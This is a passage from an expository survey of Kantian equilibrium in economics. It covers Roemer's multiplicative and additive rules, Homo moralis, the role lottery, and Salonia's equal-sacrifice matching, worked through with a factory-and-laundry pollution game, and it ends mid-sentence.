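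The additive rule also works for taxes. Suppose a government takes a share of everyone's wages and divides the proceeds equally. A worker in a large economy who considers only her own hours gets just her after-tax wage for another hour, so the tax discourages her from working. If she imagines everyone working another hour, she also counts her share of the extra tax. When all workers are equally productive per unit of effort, her after-tax wage and that share add up to her full wage, so the tax no longer affects how much she wants to work.

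Roemer thinks many people ask what they would like everyone to do, but he considers the multiplicative and additive questions unnatural and offers them as recommendations. A community that scales everyone's fishing by a common factor must accept that the owner of a faster boat deserves the advantage it gives her. He suggests that if any fishing or hunting society learned to reason in these ways, it probably did so through random cultural change. Elinor Ostrom, a political scientist who studied such communities, reported no evidence of Kantian thinking in them.

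### Which games Roemer had in mind

*How we cooperate … perhaps* (Roemer 2015) defines both concepts for games in which all players choose from "a common non-negative interval". Roemer's 2018 lecture slides, *How we cooperate*, let every player choose any non-negative number. The definition in his 2019 paper requires only that each player's strategies form an interval of real numbers. Read literally, it covers a factory that chooses tonnes and a laundry that chooses euros. But in his main economic examples, all players choose the same kind of thing, such as how much to work or contribute.

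In those economies, people's efforts must also be comparable because the catch depends on their sum, and a strong fisher's hour adds more to that sum than a weak fisher's. Roemer therefore measures effort in "efficiency units", which are hours multiplied by skill. The multiplicative rule would give the same answer in plain hours, because 10% more hours means 10% more efficiency units for everyone. The additive rule would give a different answer, since, as Roemer points out, subtracting the same number of efficiency units from every hunter gives the better hunters less time off.

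The multiplicative rule therefore doesn't need a common unit, even though Roemer usually assumes a common strategy space. Each player can measure her actions in her own unit, as long as everybody agrees on what counts as zero and what counts as twice as much.

### Tonnes and euros

In the continuous game, the factory abates a tonnes of waste and the laundry pays t thousand euros. If both amounts are multiplied by r, the payoffs are

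- factory: rt − r²a²/2
- laundry: 6ra − r²a² − rt

For both payoffs to be largest at r = 1, their slopes there must be zero. This gives t = a² for the factory and t = 6a − 2a² for the laundry, so either a = 2 and t = 4, or a = t = 0. In the first case the payoffs are (2, 4), and both players do better than at the Nash equilibrium. The second case is the Nash equilibrium, which passes the test only because scaling zero actions leaves them unchanged.

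The positive solution is the same one we found by matching *a* tonnes of abatement with a payment of 2*a*. That method required somebody to propose a matching and adjust it until both players agreed. With scaling, the current actions determine the matching, because 1% of the abatement is matched with 1% of the payment. The result is the same whether the payment is counted in dollars or in units of €500.

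The result does change if we measure abatement by its cost to the factory, a²/2. Doubling the cost then multiplies the tonnes by only about 1.41. The factory gets r(t − a²/2), which is largest at r = 1 only if the payment equals the cost, and the factory is then indifferent to every change of scale. The laundry wants no change at a = 2 and t = 2, which gives payoffs of (0, 6). The outcome is still efficient, but the laundry now takes the entire gain.

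More generally, suppose we measure abatement by a to the power p. A 1% increase in this measure raises the tonnes abated by about 1/p per cent, so the conditions become t = a²/p and t = (6a − 2a²)/p. For every p from 1/2 to 2, the equilibrium has a = 2 and a payment of 4/p.

| Measure of abatement | Abatement (tonnes) | Payment (€ thousand) | Payoffs (factory, laundry) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square root of tonnes (p = 1/2) | 2 | 8 | 6, 0 |
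| Tonnes to the power 0.8 | 2 | 5 | 3, 3 |
| Tonnes | 2 | 4 | 2, 4 |
| Cost, or tonnes squared (p = 2) | 2 | 2 | 0, 6 |

The choice of measure can therefore produce any division of the gains, including Nash's bargaining solution, (3, 3). The choice of zero point can do the same. For example, if the laundry pays a basic fee of €1,000 and the players scale only the payment above that fee, the equilibrium payment is €5,000 and each player again gets 3.

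If the players cared about each other, the outcome their measure selects would still be an equilibrium. Scaling both actions by a common factor wouldn't raise either player's own payoff there, so it wouldn't raise a weighted sum of the two payoffs, however much weight each player gives the other's. Roemer found more generally that altruism leaves the Kantian equilibria of his production economies unchanged.

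The additive rule, under which both players add the same number to their actions, does worse here. If the payment is measured in thousands of euros, the factory wants no change at a = 1 and the laundry wants none at a = 2.5. The only additive equilibria are at the boundary of the game, where the factory abates at least 2.5 tonnes and receives nothing. If the payment is measured in units of €2,000, both players want no change at a = 2 for any positive payment. The right unit therefore gives the efficient abatement but doesn't determine the payment. It even allows payments that would leave one player worse off than at the Nash equilibrium.

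### What the discrete game lacks

Multiplicative equilibrium requires less than a common strategy space, but each player's actions must still be numbers with a meaningful zero and meaningful ratios. Length meets both conditions, since 10% more metres is also 10% more feet, but temperature in everyday units doesn't, because a 10% rise in degrees Celsius isn't a 10% rise in degrees Fahrenheit.

In the discrete game, the factory filters or dumps, and the laundry pays, pays nothing or moves. These actions can't be scaled, since "10% more moving" has no meaning. We could assign numbers to the five actions, but there are many ways to do so, and the players' reasoning would depend on which one we picked. *Game-Theoretic Models of Moral and Other-Regarding Agents* likewise describes extending Kantian equilibrium to general finite games as problematic.

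Actions that aren't numbers can sometimes be scaled by scaling their probabilities. Roemer models a strike this way, with each worker choosing a probability of striking. We could let the factory choose a probability of filtering and the laundry a probability of paying, but then we must decide what the laundry does when it doesn't pay. If we assume it moves, then it is a multiplicative equilibrium for the factory to filter and the laundry to pay, both with certainty, because neither player would want to scale both probabilities down.

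However, it is also an equilibrium for the factory to always filter while the laundry pays with probability 3/4 and otherwise moves. The payoffs are 0.25 and 1.75, compared with 1 and 2 if the laundry always pays. Both players would gain if the laundry paid more often, but they can't scale both probabilities up because the factory's is already 1, which is the case where the efficiency proof fails.

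### Does the theory need a privileged scale?

In 2020, the *Erasmus Journal for Philosophy and Economics* published a symposium on Roemer's book. In *Normative Aspects of Kantian Equilibrium*, Sher (2020) objected that the theory needs a privileged scale for measuring actions. Nash equilibrium does not need one, because it considers only changes to one player's action at a time, and these can be described on any scale.

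Roemer (2020), in *Response to Braham and van Hees, Sher, Vallentyne, and Laslier*, wrote that his critics had made him rethink several claims and that he had been ambiguous. The mathematics behind Sher's objection is not in doubt. Sloev and Lianos (2026), in *Moral Geometry*, cite both Sher and Roemer in stating that multiplicative equilibrium can change if we stretch or compress the scale of actions. The open question is whether a situation gives its players a reason to use one scale rather than another.

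When fishers share a lake and keep their own catches, measuring effort from the wrong zero leads them to choose the wrong efforts and wastes part of what the lake could provide, which is why the additive rule left them with a total of 26.73 rather than 27. Roemer can therefore defend the usual scale by pointing to how the fishers divide the catch.

The factory and the laundry have no such reason. The factory abates 2 tonnes in every row of the table, so we can't use efficiency to decide whether to count tonnes or costs. The choice of scale affects only who gets the money. A factory manager thinking about what she is giving up could reasonably choose the cost, though tonnes may seem the more natural measure. Sher's objection is therefore much more serious for players with different kinds of action than for the fishers Roemer had in mind.

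The symposium also belongs to a debate about whether Kantian reasoning is rational or depends on motives other than material gain. Sloev and Lianos place *Kantian Kantian Optimization*, the contribution of the philosophers Matthew Braham and Martin van Hees, in this debate. Part of the problem is that a player who reasons in the Nash way can exploit Kantians. Roemer answers that many people are conditional Kantians, who cooperate only once enough others do. He calls people who cooperate regardless "saints" and thinks almost every successful case of Kantian cooperation needed some of them to start.

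### Moving the zero

In their work on reference points, published in May 2026, Sloev and Lianos protected Kantians from exploitation by changing the zero. They study pairs of players who contribute to a public good. Player i's payoff is

b(xᵢ + xⱼ) − c(xᵢ),

where xᵢ is her contribution, b is the benefit of each unit to each player, and c is a cost that rises faster and faster. Somebody who reasons in the Nash way always contributes the amount xᴺ at which the marginal cost is b. The efficient equal contribution, xᴾ, is larger, because its marginal cost is 2b.

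For example, let b be 1 and the cost x²/2. Then xᴺ is 1 and xᴾ is 2. Two Nash players get 1.5 each, and two Kantians can get 2 each. When a Kantian meets a Nash player, she imagines scaling both contributions, although the other player will give 1 whatever she does. She therefore contributes about 1.62 and gets about 1.31, less than the 1.5 she would get by playing Nash. The Nash player gets about 2.12.

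If Kantians scale only the part of each contribution above xᴺ, the Nash player's contribution stays at 1, because he gives nothing above xᴺ. The Kantian's best response is then to give 1 as well. Two Kantians can still both contribute 2.

| | Payoff with zero at no contribution | Payoff with zero at the Nash contribution |
|---|---|---|
| **Kantian meets Kantian** | 2 | 2 |
| **Kantian meets Nash player** | 1.31 | 1.5 |
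| **Nash player meets Kantian** | 2.12 | 1.5 |
| **Nash player meets Nash player** | 1.5 | 1.5 |

With the usual zero, it is better to be a Nash player than a Kantian, whoever one meets. With the new zero, a Kantian does better than a Nash player when meeting another Kantian, and no worse when meeting a Nash player. Sloev and Lianos show that the same holds for any b and any cost of the kind they assume. If people meet at random and the more successful type spreads, a few Nash players can't invade a population of Kantians, but in a population of Nash players, any positive share of Kantians does better than the rest.

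Earlier models protected Kantians by having them switch to Nash reasoning when they met a Nash player. Here the Kantian applies the same test to everyone, though in practice she also stops cooperating with Nash players. The result assumes that players can recognise each other's type. It also needs to assume that two Kantians choose the better of their two equilibria, because the test also allows both to contribute xᴺ.

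Setting the zero at the Nash equilibrium also rules out any profile that leaves someone worse off than that equilibrium, because multiplying everybody's departure from it by zero takes them back to it. If our two fishers scale their cuts from their Nash efforts, they fish about 2.72 and 1.75 units and get 16.77 and 10.13. Both do better than at the Nash equilibrium, unlike under the usual rule, but their total is 26.90 rather than 27 because this zero no longer matches the way they share the catch.

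For the factory and the laundry, the zero is already in the right place, since their Nash equilibrium is no abatement and no payment. A Kantian factory would abate nothing if the laundry never paid, and a Kantian laundry would pay nothing if the factory never abated. All the equilibria in the table of measures leave both players with at least 0, as they should. But agreeing on the zero doesn't settle whether to count tonnes or costs, so the division of the gain of 6 is still open.

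### Choosing the scale to one's own advantage

If the scale affects the outcome, a player may want to choose it for her own benefit. *Moral Geometry*, which followed in June 2026, studies this possibility for one Kantian and one Nash player with the same kind of action. The Kantian publicly commits to a scale, and then both players act. The scale determines what the Kantian regards as an equal proportional change, but doesn't affect the payoffs or the available actions.

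Call the Nash player 1 and the Kantian 2. The Kantian's condition for wanting no small change is

g(x₁) · x₁ · ∂u₂/∂x₁ + g(x₂) · x₂ · ∂u₂/∂x₂ = 0,

where g(x) is the percentage by which an action at level x changes when its measure on the chosen scale rises by 1%. On the ordinary scale, g is 1 everywhere. By choosing a scale that makes g(x₁) small compared with g(x₂), the Kantian can imagine the other player hardly responding when she changes her own action.

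In the first example, two firms with no production costs choose how much to produce and sell at a price of 10 minus their total output. If both reason in the Nash way, each produces 3.33 and earns 11.11. A Kantian firm on the ordinary scale produces less, because it would like both firms to cut back. A Nash rival responds by producing more, and in the only solution the Kantian firm produces nothing and the rival is a monopolist.

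The Kantian can protect itself by choosing a scale on which it reasons almost exactly like a Nash player. This can bring its profit as close as it likes to the Nash profit, but never above it. To earn 10.94, for instance, it produces 3.23 while its rival produces 3.38. This requires g to be about 23 times as large at 3.23 as at 3.38, although the two outputs differ by less than 5%. Such a scale is hard to justify as a natural measure of output.

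In the second example, two firms choose prices for similar products, again with no production costs. Firm 2 sells 10 − p₂ + 0.5p₁ units, and firm 1's sales follow the same pattern. In the Nash equilibrium, both charge 6.67 and earn 44.44. On the ordinary scale, the Kantian charges 8.57 and earns only 42.86. But a firm here raises its price when its rival does, so the Kantian can gain by credibly committing to a moderately higher price. With the right scale, it charges 7.14, its rival charges 6.79, and the Kantian earns 44.64, the same as if it could set its price first, knowing how the rival would respond. That is less than half a per cent above the Nash profit. The rival gains more, earning about 46.05.

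Sloev and Lianos check only that the Kantian wouldn't want a small proportional change in these examples. Whether it would want a large one depends on the rest of the scale, which they leave partly unspecified. They also require one increasing scale for both players' actions, because they take the moral rule to apply equally to everyone. When players choose prices, the Kantian would have much more freedom to shape the outcome if it could choose a separate scale for each player.

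The factory and the laundry can't meet that requirement, because tonnes and euros need separate scales from the start. If both are Kantians, they have opposite interests in choosing the scales. The factory prefers to measure abatement by the square root of tonnes, which gives it the entire gain of 6, while the laundry prefers to measure it by cost, which gives the laundry the entire gain.

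## Choosing before one's role is known, 2013 to 2025

The factory and the laundry want different scales because each knows its role. If they had to choose before learning their roles, their interests would coincide. Several economists have used this idea to extend universalisation to players with different actions. They imagine that a coin toss assigns the roles and each player decides beforehand what she would do in each role.

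### A plan for both roles

Two players whose roles have different strategy sets, S₁ and S₂, have a common strategy space if they choose their strategies before a fair coin assigns the roles. A strategy is then a pair (s₁, s₂), meaning "do s₁ in the first role and s₂ in the second", and both players choose from the same set of pairs. Alger and Weibull (2013), in *Homo Moralis*, credit this construction to the game theorist Reinhard Selten, who used it in 1980 to study animal conflicts between unequal opponents.

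In the discrete game, each player has six plans, such as "dump as the factory, move as the laundry". If both adopt the same plan, the outcome is one of the six cells of the original table, regardless of who gets which role. The new game therefore has a diagonal, which consists of those six cells. A player has an even chance of receiving either payoff in a cell, so she expects half the total. The highest total is 3, so she expects 1.5 from either "filter, pay" or "filter, pay nothing". Both plans are simple Kantian equilibria.

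The players don't have to decide whether filtering resembles paying, but each must now compare the factory's payoff with the laundry's, because she could end up with either. The economist John Harsanyi used a similar thought experiment in the 1950s to argue for utilitarianism, the view that we should maximise total or average well-being. *The impartial observer theorem of social ethics* (Mongin 2001) shows that his argument needs two strong assumptions. Each chooser must give herself an equal chance of being each person, and all choosers must agree on how good it is to be a particular person in a particular situation. Otherwise each chooser may arrive at a different weighted sum. In the discrete game, someone who counts the laundry's payoffs double wants the laundry to pay nothing, while someone who counts the factory's payoffs double wants the laundry to pay.

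### Homo moralis

Alger and Weibull wanted to know which preferences evolution would favour. Their answer is a type of person they call *Homo moralis*, whose utility is

u_κ(x, y) = (1 − κ)·π(x, y) + κ·π(x, x).

Here x is her strategy, y is the other player's, and π(x, y) is the payoff she receives. The second term is the payoff she would receive if the other player also chose x. The number κ, between 0 and 1, is her *degree of morality*. At κ = 0 she is purely self-interested, and at κ = 1 she considers only the payoff she would receive if both players chose x.

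In the public-good game with a benefit of 1 per unit and a cost of x²/2 for contributing x, selfish people contribute 1 each, Homo moralis contributes 1 + κ, and the efficient contribution is 2.

In the evolutionary model, people meet in pairs and choose what they like best, without knowing their partner's preferences. The payoffs they earn determine which preferences spread, so the result depends on whether people with the same preferences tend to meet. The *index of assortativity*, σ, measures how much more likely a person is to meet someone with a given set of preferences if she has them herself, when the alternative preferences are very rare. It is 0 if people meet entirely at random. It is 1/2 between siblings who each copy the preferences of one parent at random, because the sibling of a child with rare preferences has an even chance of sharing them.

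Suppose siblings play the public-good game and almost everyone has κ = 1/2. They each contribute 1.5 and earn 1.875. A rare selfish child contributes 1. Her sibling is also selfish half the time, so she earns 1.75 on average. A rare child with κ = 1 contributes 2 and also averages 1.75, so neither rare type can spread.

A rare newcomer who plays y among people who play x earns (1 − σ)·π(y, x) + σ·π(y, y) on average. This is the utility of Homo moralis with κ = σ. If everyone else maximises it, the newcomer can't do better. Alger and Weibull prove that these preferences are stable against any newcomers who behave differently, provided that Homo moralis has only one best reply to her own equilibrium strategy. They also show that, if evolution can produce a wide enough range of preferences, a type that settles on a single strategy can be invaded unless Homo moralis with κ = σ would settle on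 it too.

*Homo Moralis and Regular Altruists* later gave a counterexample to the theorem and a way to repair it. The paper also showed that the theorem fails if people can randomise or can coordinate on equilibria in which they act differently. When people can randomise, any stable preferences lead to the same behaviour as ordinary altruism.

Alger and Weibull extend the model to asymmetric games by assuming that each person is equally likely to find herself in either role. This is reasonable for siblings, one of whom may be rich this year and the other the next, but not for people whose roles depend on which group they belong to. Alger and Weibull also consider pairs from two recognisably different groups. A new set of values starts in one group, so its first carriers never meet a carrier in the other. Assortativity between the groups is therefore zero, and so is the degree of morality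 the model predicts. If factory owners learn their values from factory owners and laundry owners from laundry owners, this version of the theory predicts that the factory will dump and the laundry will move.

### Dictators, ultimatums and trust

Three standard experiments on sharing have asymmetric roles. In the *dictator game*, one player has money and may give some to the other. Alger and Weibull let a coin decide who is rich. If v(w) is the value of having wealth w, and each extra euro is worth less than the last, Homo moralis gives an amount x such that

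v′(rich wealth − x) = κ·v′(poor wealth + x),

where v′ is the value of one more euro. She gives nothing if even the first euro is worth more to her than κ times its value to the other player. Suppose the rich player has €90, the poor one has €10, and v is the logarithm of wealth. With κ = 1 the rich player gives €40, which leaves them equal. With κ = 1/2 she gives €23.33 and keeps twice as much as the other player ends up with. With κ of 1/9 or less she gives nothing.

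Alger and Weibull describe this generosity as a kind of insurance. A rule that the rich give to the poor makes each player's wealth depend less on the coin.

In the *ultimatum game*, one player proposes how to divide a sum of money, and both get nothing if the other rejects the proposal. When two players with the same κ meet, an equal split is always possible. Many other divisions are also possible if κ is below 1, but none are if κ = 1.

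In *How we cooperate*, Roemer also adds an opening move in which chance decides who goes first. In his version of the dictator game, the dictator gives away half the money. In the ultimatum game, a Kantian reasons that if she would keep a certain share as the proposer, she must let the other player keep that share when the roles are reversed. She therefore has to accept whatever is left, and in equilibrium each gets half. In the trust game, the first player can send money that grows on the way, and the second decides how much to return. Roemer's first player sends everything, and the second returns at least as much as the first sent.

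The equal splits depend on players valuing extra money less the more they have. A player who cares only about her average winnings expects half the prize under any division, if both players would propose the same one.

### The two firms behind the veil

This matters for the continuous game, where both payoffs are amounts of money. A plan is now a pair (a, t), under which a player abates a tonnes if she is the factory and pays t if she is the laundry. If both players adopt it, each expects half of 6a − (3/2)a². The payment cancels out because each player is as likely to receive it as to make it. With κ = 1, each player therefore wants 2 tonnes of abatement and doesn't care how large the payment is.

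With κ below 1, the payment no longer cancels. In the actual game, a player who plans to pay more as the laundry doesn't receive more as the factory, since that depends on the other player's plan. She therefore plans to pay nothing. Abatement costs her a²/2 as the factory, whatever the other player does, so she chooses a to maximise

(1 − κ)(−a²/2) + κ(6a − (3/2)a²).

The maximum is at a = 6κ/(1 + 2κ).

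| Degree of morality κ | Abatement (tonnes) | Payment (€ thousand) | Payoffs (factory, laundry) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0, 0 |
| 1/4 | 1 | 0 | −0.5, 5 |
| 1/2 | 1.5 | 0 | −1.125, 6.75 |
| 3/4 | 1.8 | 0 | −1.62, 7.56 |
| 1 | 2 | any amount t | t − 2, 8 − t |

Between the two extremes, greater morality brings the abatement closer to the efficient level and makes the factory, which would get 0 at the Nash equilibrium, worse off. Salonia (2025), in *A Foundation for Universalisation in Games*, notes that choosing behind the veil always leads to efficient outcomes when κ = 1 but gives no weight to inequality.

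Either of two changes would make the players care about the size of the payment at κ = 1. First, if both players valued extra money less the more they had, and in the same way, they would want equal payoffs in the two roles. They would then choose to abate 2 tonnes and pay €5,000, which gives each of them 3, as in Nash's bargaining solution. Second, if the coin were even slightly more likely to make one player the factory, that player would want the payment to be as large as possible and her opponent would want it to be zero, so they would no longer agree on a plan.

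In the discrete game, "filter, pay nothing" is an equilibrium if κ is at least 0.4. It gives the factory −2 and the laundry 5. "Filter, pay" is the only cell that both players prefer to the Nash equilibrium, but it is an equilibrium only at κ = 1, where it ties with "filter, pay nothing". The role lottery therefore never selects it uniquely.

### How this differs from altruism

An altruist who gives the other player's payoff a weight of κ would behave much the same way. As the factory in the continuous game, she would maximise t − a²/2 + κ(6a − a² − t), which also gives a = 6κ/(1 + 2κ). As the laundry, she would pay nothing unless κ were 1, because she would value a euro held by the factory less than one of her own.

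*Universalization and altruism* (Laslier, 2021) proves that, in any two-player game, if a plan is an equilibrium for players who universalise behind the veil with weight κ, its actions are also an equilibrium for altruists with weight κ who know their roles. This is because, when a player changes only her plan's action for the factory's role, her own payoff as the factory changes both in the actual game and in the imagined one where both players follow her plan, so it has a total weight of (1 − κ) + κ = 1. The laundry's payoff changes only in the imagined game, so it has a weight of κ.

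The converse is false because someone behind the veil can also change both parts of her plan at once. Suppose both players in the discrete game plan to dump and move, which gives each an expected payoff of 0.5. Even perfect altruists can be stuck there. If only one player switched to "filter, pay nothing", she would get −2 as the factory and 0 as the laundry, an average of −1. If both switched, her expected payoff would be 1.5. Her utility from switching is therefore −(1 − κ) + 1.5κ, which exceeds 0.5 when κ is above 0.6.

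So a sufficiently moral player leaves the bad equilibrium, but she also filters even when she is certain that the laundry has moved and nobody will use the clean water. An altruist would not filter in that case, because it would help no one.

Laslier's own example is a Prisoner's Dilemma in which each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 2.5 and the cooperator gets 0. Mutual cooperation is an equilibrium for altruists with a weight of at least 1/4, and for players behind the veil with a weight of at least 1/3. Mutual defection is an equilibrium for altruists with a weight of up to 2/3, and for players behind the veil with a weight of up to 1/2.

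Meeting Homo moralis can also leave a person worse off than meeting someone selfish when roles are not assigned at random. Alger and Weibull describe a visitor to a country where everyone always makes the same choice in a game like the relabelled battle of the sexes. Everyone picks their own favourite event, so the inhabitants never meet and get nothing. A selfish visitor picks the inhabitant's favourite, since 1 is better than 0, and the inhabitant gets 2. An altruist does the same. But a visitor with κ = 1 tosses a coin to choose the event, because that would be best if both did it, and the inhabitant's expected payoff is only 1.

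### A lottery that never takes place

At κ = 1/2 in the continuous game, each player expects about 2.81 before the coin toss, compared with 0 at the Nash equilibrium, so both would accept the plan. If they tossed again every year, each player's gains as the laundry would offset its losses as the factory over time. But the factory in our example could never have been the laundry, so nothing offsets its loss of 1.125, which it can avoid by dumping.

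Laslier gives two reasons for taking the imaginary lottery seriously. One is that a plan for every role has the form of a Kantian maxim, which leads to different actions in different circumstances. The other is that the same genes can occur in either role, so a man's genes also contain instructions for what he would do if he were a woman. This could explain how people came to be disposed to follow such plans, but it doesn't give a person who knows her role a reason to follow one. She has a reason if she already thinks morality requires her to be impartial between the roles, but the lottery doesn't give her a way to cooperate that also serves her own interests.

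In *A Model for Partial Kantian Cooperation*, Kordonis (2016) likewise doubts that people will accept one of Roemer's equilibria if they can do better by acting alone.

In Kordonis's model, a player imagines that she belongs to a group, such as a class, a religion or a nation, whose members are all bound to one strategy. The strategy assigns an action to each type of member, where a type describes a member's position and preferences. The player works out which strategy would be best for the group if nobody outside it changed their behaviour, and then does her own part. In equilibrium, every player does this correctly given what the others actually do. Because the group is imaginary, she may include someone who doesn't include her.

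Several familiar theories are special cases. If each player's group contains only herself, the result is a Nash equilibrium. If it contains everyone and she minimises the average cost to its members, the result is Harsanyi's utilitarian solution. If she is instead so averse to risk that only the worst-off member matters, the result is the solution of the philosopher John Rawls, who wanted institutions to be as good as possible for the people worst off under them.

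Under the worst-off rule, filter and pay is the best cell in the discrete game between the factory and the laundry, because the lower payoff in it is 1 and no other cell gives both players more than 0. In the continuous game, the rule selects 2 tonnes and a payment of €5,000. It therefore determines the payment, which maximising the average does not, but the players must still be able to tell which of them is worse off. Kordonis thinks that a theory meant to describe behaviour doesn't require them to agree on this, only that each player has a view of how the others fare.

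Kordonis also argues that partial Kantian reasoning works better than altruism. In his example, many identical fishers share a lake. Each fishes 1/3 of a unit if selfish, and the efficient amount is 1/4. Fishers who imagine that half of the others follow their strategy fish 0.286, and the altruists he compares them with fish 0.3. But the comparison depends on which degree of altruism we match to that imagined half. Kordonis's altruists give the others' payoffs only a third of the weight they give their own. If we raise this weight to one half, they also fish 0.286, as we would expect from Laslier's result.

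### What people do in experiments

In the experiment by Bosch-Domènech and Silvestre, 28% of participants chose circle, the cooperative action, when they faced another person, and none did when the temperature decided the result. Seventeen of the 20 who faced the temperature explained that square pays more either way. Participants who faced another person didn't give that reason, although it applied equally to them. In another version, the experimenters assured participants that the other player was choosing circle, and 49% chose circle too.

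This increase is hard to explain with a fixed degree of morality. Choosing circle costs a player €5 whatever the other does, and she would gain €4 if both chose circle rather than square. Homo moralis therefore chooses circle if 4κ > 5(1 − κ), or κ > 5/9. Her expectations about the other player make no difference, and the same is true of an altruist, who gives up €5 so that the other player gains €9. Bosch-Domènech and Silvestre suggest that some people would like to cooperate but find it too risky. If losing €5 hurts a player with €6 more than one with €15, Homo moralis would also cooperate more readily after the assurance.

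Both players in this experiment have the same two actions and the same payoffs, so it doesn't test universalisation between different roles. Studies by Topi Miettinen and colleagues (2020) and by Boris van Leeuwen and Ingela Alger (2024) come closer. According to Laslier, they use sequential versions of symmetric games such as the Prisoner's Dilemma, or small games such as the dictator game in which the players have different roles. Each participant says what she would do as the first mover and as the second mover. The researchers also ask what she expects others to do, and test which utility function best fits her choices. Miettinen and colleagues compare six utility functions.

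Laslier finds it remarkable how well Homo moralis describes the choices in these experiments. Salonia adds that, in van Leeuwen and Alger's results, the same person can both universalise and care about other people's payoffs.

The researchers need each participant's choices in both roles because the theory uses both. An altruist in the role of the factory considers what the laundry will do, while Homo moralis also considers what she herself would do as the laundry. But the experiment has participants decide for both roles, whereas someone who was only ever the factory would have to imagine being the laundry. People who universalise in this setting may therefore not do so when they have only ever had one role and expect to keep it.

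Laslier also describes an experiment by Ryan Oprea and colleagues (2011) in which fixed roles changed behaviour. Participants played hawk-dove, a game in which each player can be aggressive or give way, and it is best to be aggressive when the other gives way. When they all belonged to one population, they settled on a mixture of the two actions. When the experimenters divided them into two populations that played against each other, behaviour moved towards one population being aggressive and the other giving way. The experiment tests how behaviour adapts over time, not whether people universalise, but it gives some support to the evolutionary claim that it matters whether the same people can occupy both roles.

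Salonia cites *The logic of universalization guides moral judgment* (Sydney Levine and colleagues, 2020) as consistent with universalisation. In *Does a veil of ignorance trigger the inner Kantian in us?*, Alger and Rivero-Wildemauwe (2024) asked whether the veil itself prompts people to universalise. If it does, experiments with a role lottery may overstate how much people universalise when there is no lottery.

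An experimenter who wanted to find out what people do in the position of the factory and the laundry would have to assign the roles permanently and ask each participant for one decision. The discrete game could be used to separate the motives by telling participants in the factory's role that the laundry had already moved, then letting them choose whether to pay for a filter that benefits nobody.

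## Judging actions alike by their payoffs, 2025 to 2026

The role lottery gives the factory and the laundry a common strategy space only if we pretend that each could have been the other. Two recent theories let the players keep their roles and use payoffs to define which of the other player's actions resembles one's own. For Salonia, two actions are alike if each costs the player who takes it the same amount. For Grillo, they are alike if the players gain equally by taking them together. When the factory and the laundry apply these rules, Salonia's can leave the factory with no gain, while Grillo's splits the gain equally.

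### Matching one player's actions with another's

Salonia describes likeness with a *universalisation function* T. For each action a of one player, including a randomised one, T(a) is the action that she imagines the other player taking in response. Her utility from a is

(1 − κ) · (her expected payoff from a, given her beliefs about the other player) + κ · u(a, T(a)),

where u is her payoff and κ is the degree of morality. If T(a) is always a itself, she is Homo moralis. If T matches equal percentage changes and κ = 1, she reasons as in a multiplicative Kantian equilibrium. Nothing in the formula requires the two players to have an action in common.

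Salonia derives the formula from five conditions on how a person ranks her own actions, given a function T:

- She can compare any two actions, her comparisons are consistent, and tiny changes in an action don't make her ranking jump.
- She is not indifferent between all her actions.
- If two actions have the same actual results whatever the other player does, she ranks them by what would happen if the other player took the matching action.
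- Suppose three actions all match the same action of the other player. Then mixing the first and the second with the third, in equal proportions, doesn't reverse her ranking of the first two.
- The same holds for any three actions whose results don't depend on the other player.

If she has enough actions to produce every possible lottery over results, her ranking meets these conditions exactly when the formula describes it. (The proof treats two actions as one if they have the same actual results and the same imagined results.) Her choices then also reveal her beliefs. Those beliefs don't change with her own action, so she isn't engaging in the magical thinking that Elster accused Kantians of.

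The fourth condition leads to a testable prediction. Ordinary expected-utility theory applies this condition, called *independence*, to all actions, which implies that tossing a coin between two actions can't be better than both of them, but for someone who universalises it can be. In the relabelled battle of the sexes, each player picks either their own favourite event or the other's. Suppose Ann has κ = 1/2 and believes that Ben will pick his own favourite with probability 2/3. Either choice then gives her an expected payoff of 2/3, but would give her nothing if Ben did the same, so each has a utility of 1/3. Tossing a coin also gives her an expected payoff of 2/3, but she would expect 3/4 if Ben tossed a coin too. The coin toss therefore has a utility of about 0.71, so she should strictly prefer it.

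In the October 2024 version, Salonia assumed independence for all actions. That assumption conflicts with the Homo moralis formula he derived from it, because it would make Ann's coin toss worth as much as either event. The 2025 version restricts the assumption, and its main prediction is that unrestricted independence fails. The older version also let a person value imagined results differently from actual ones, and needed another axiom to make the two valuations agree.

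Roemer says that Kantians have ordinary selfish preferences but optimise differently. Salonia disagrees, arguing that no observation could distinguish a different way of optimising from different preferences, since economists take different choices in the same situation to reveal different preferences.

He also gives an example in which no ranking of monetary results fits her choices. Two players each choose left, middle or right. Each gets 1 if both choose left, or if one chooses middle and the other right, and otherwise they get nothing. A player with κ = 1 chooses left whatever she expects the other to do. If she expects left or middle with equal probability, left gives her a half chance of 1 and middle gives her nothing. If she expects middle or right with equal probability, she still chooses left, though it gives her nothing and middle would give her a half chance of 1. Salonia concludes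 that the money she receives is a poor measure of her welfare.

The example depends on how the actions are labelled, though. If we swap the labels "middle" and "right" for one player, each of the three actions gives a payoff of 1 when both players choose it, and she no longer has a reason to insist on left. Salonia wanted a version of universalisation that would give the same result however the actions were labelled.

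### Equal sacrifice

His proposal borrows from John Stuart Mill's principle that taxes should demand an equal sacrifice from everyone. Each player first finds the profile that gives her the highest payoff. Keeping the other player's part of that profile fixed, she works out how far each of her own actions would lower her payoff. She then matches her action with the other player's action that would lower his payoff by the same amount, s, from his own best profile.

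Suppose a Prisoner's Dilemma pays each player 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, and if only one defects, it pays the defector 3 and the cooperator 0. Cooperating with probability p lowers a player's best possible payoff from 3 to 3 − p. This sacrifice is the same for both players, so "cooperate with probability p" matches the same action by the other player. If both do this, each expects 1 + p, so each wants to cooperate for certain. Salonia shows more generally that in symmetric games, an action that is best under equal sacrifice (with κ = 1) is also one that a player would most like everyone to take.

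In the battle of the sexes, each player's best payoff is 2, at their own favourite event. A player who goes there with probability 1 − s/2 gives up s, so the rule matches Ann's chance of choosing the dance with Ben's chance of choosing the boxing. Roemer had to rename the actions to get that matching, but here it follows from the payoffs. This partly answers Gold's worry that an economist can pick any description that suits him. Each player expects 3(1 − s/2)(s/2), which is largest at s = 1, where both choose each event with probability 1/2 and expect 3/4. Both versions of Salonia's paper instead give s = 2/3 and a payoff of 3/2. At s = 2/3 each player would expect only 2/3, and 3/2 is the sum of the two players' payoffs at s = 1. The outcome is still inefficient, as Salonia acknowledges.

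Now take the discrete game without the option of moving. The factory's best payoff is 3, when it dumps and the laundry pays. Filtering costs it 2, so filtering with probability s/2 is a sacrifice of s. The laundry's best payoff is 5, when the factory filters and it pays nothing. Paying costs it 3, so it sacrifices s by paying with probability s/3. If both make the sacrifice s, the payoffs are

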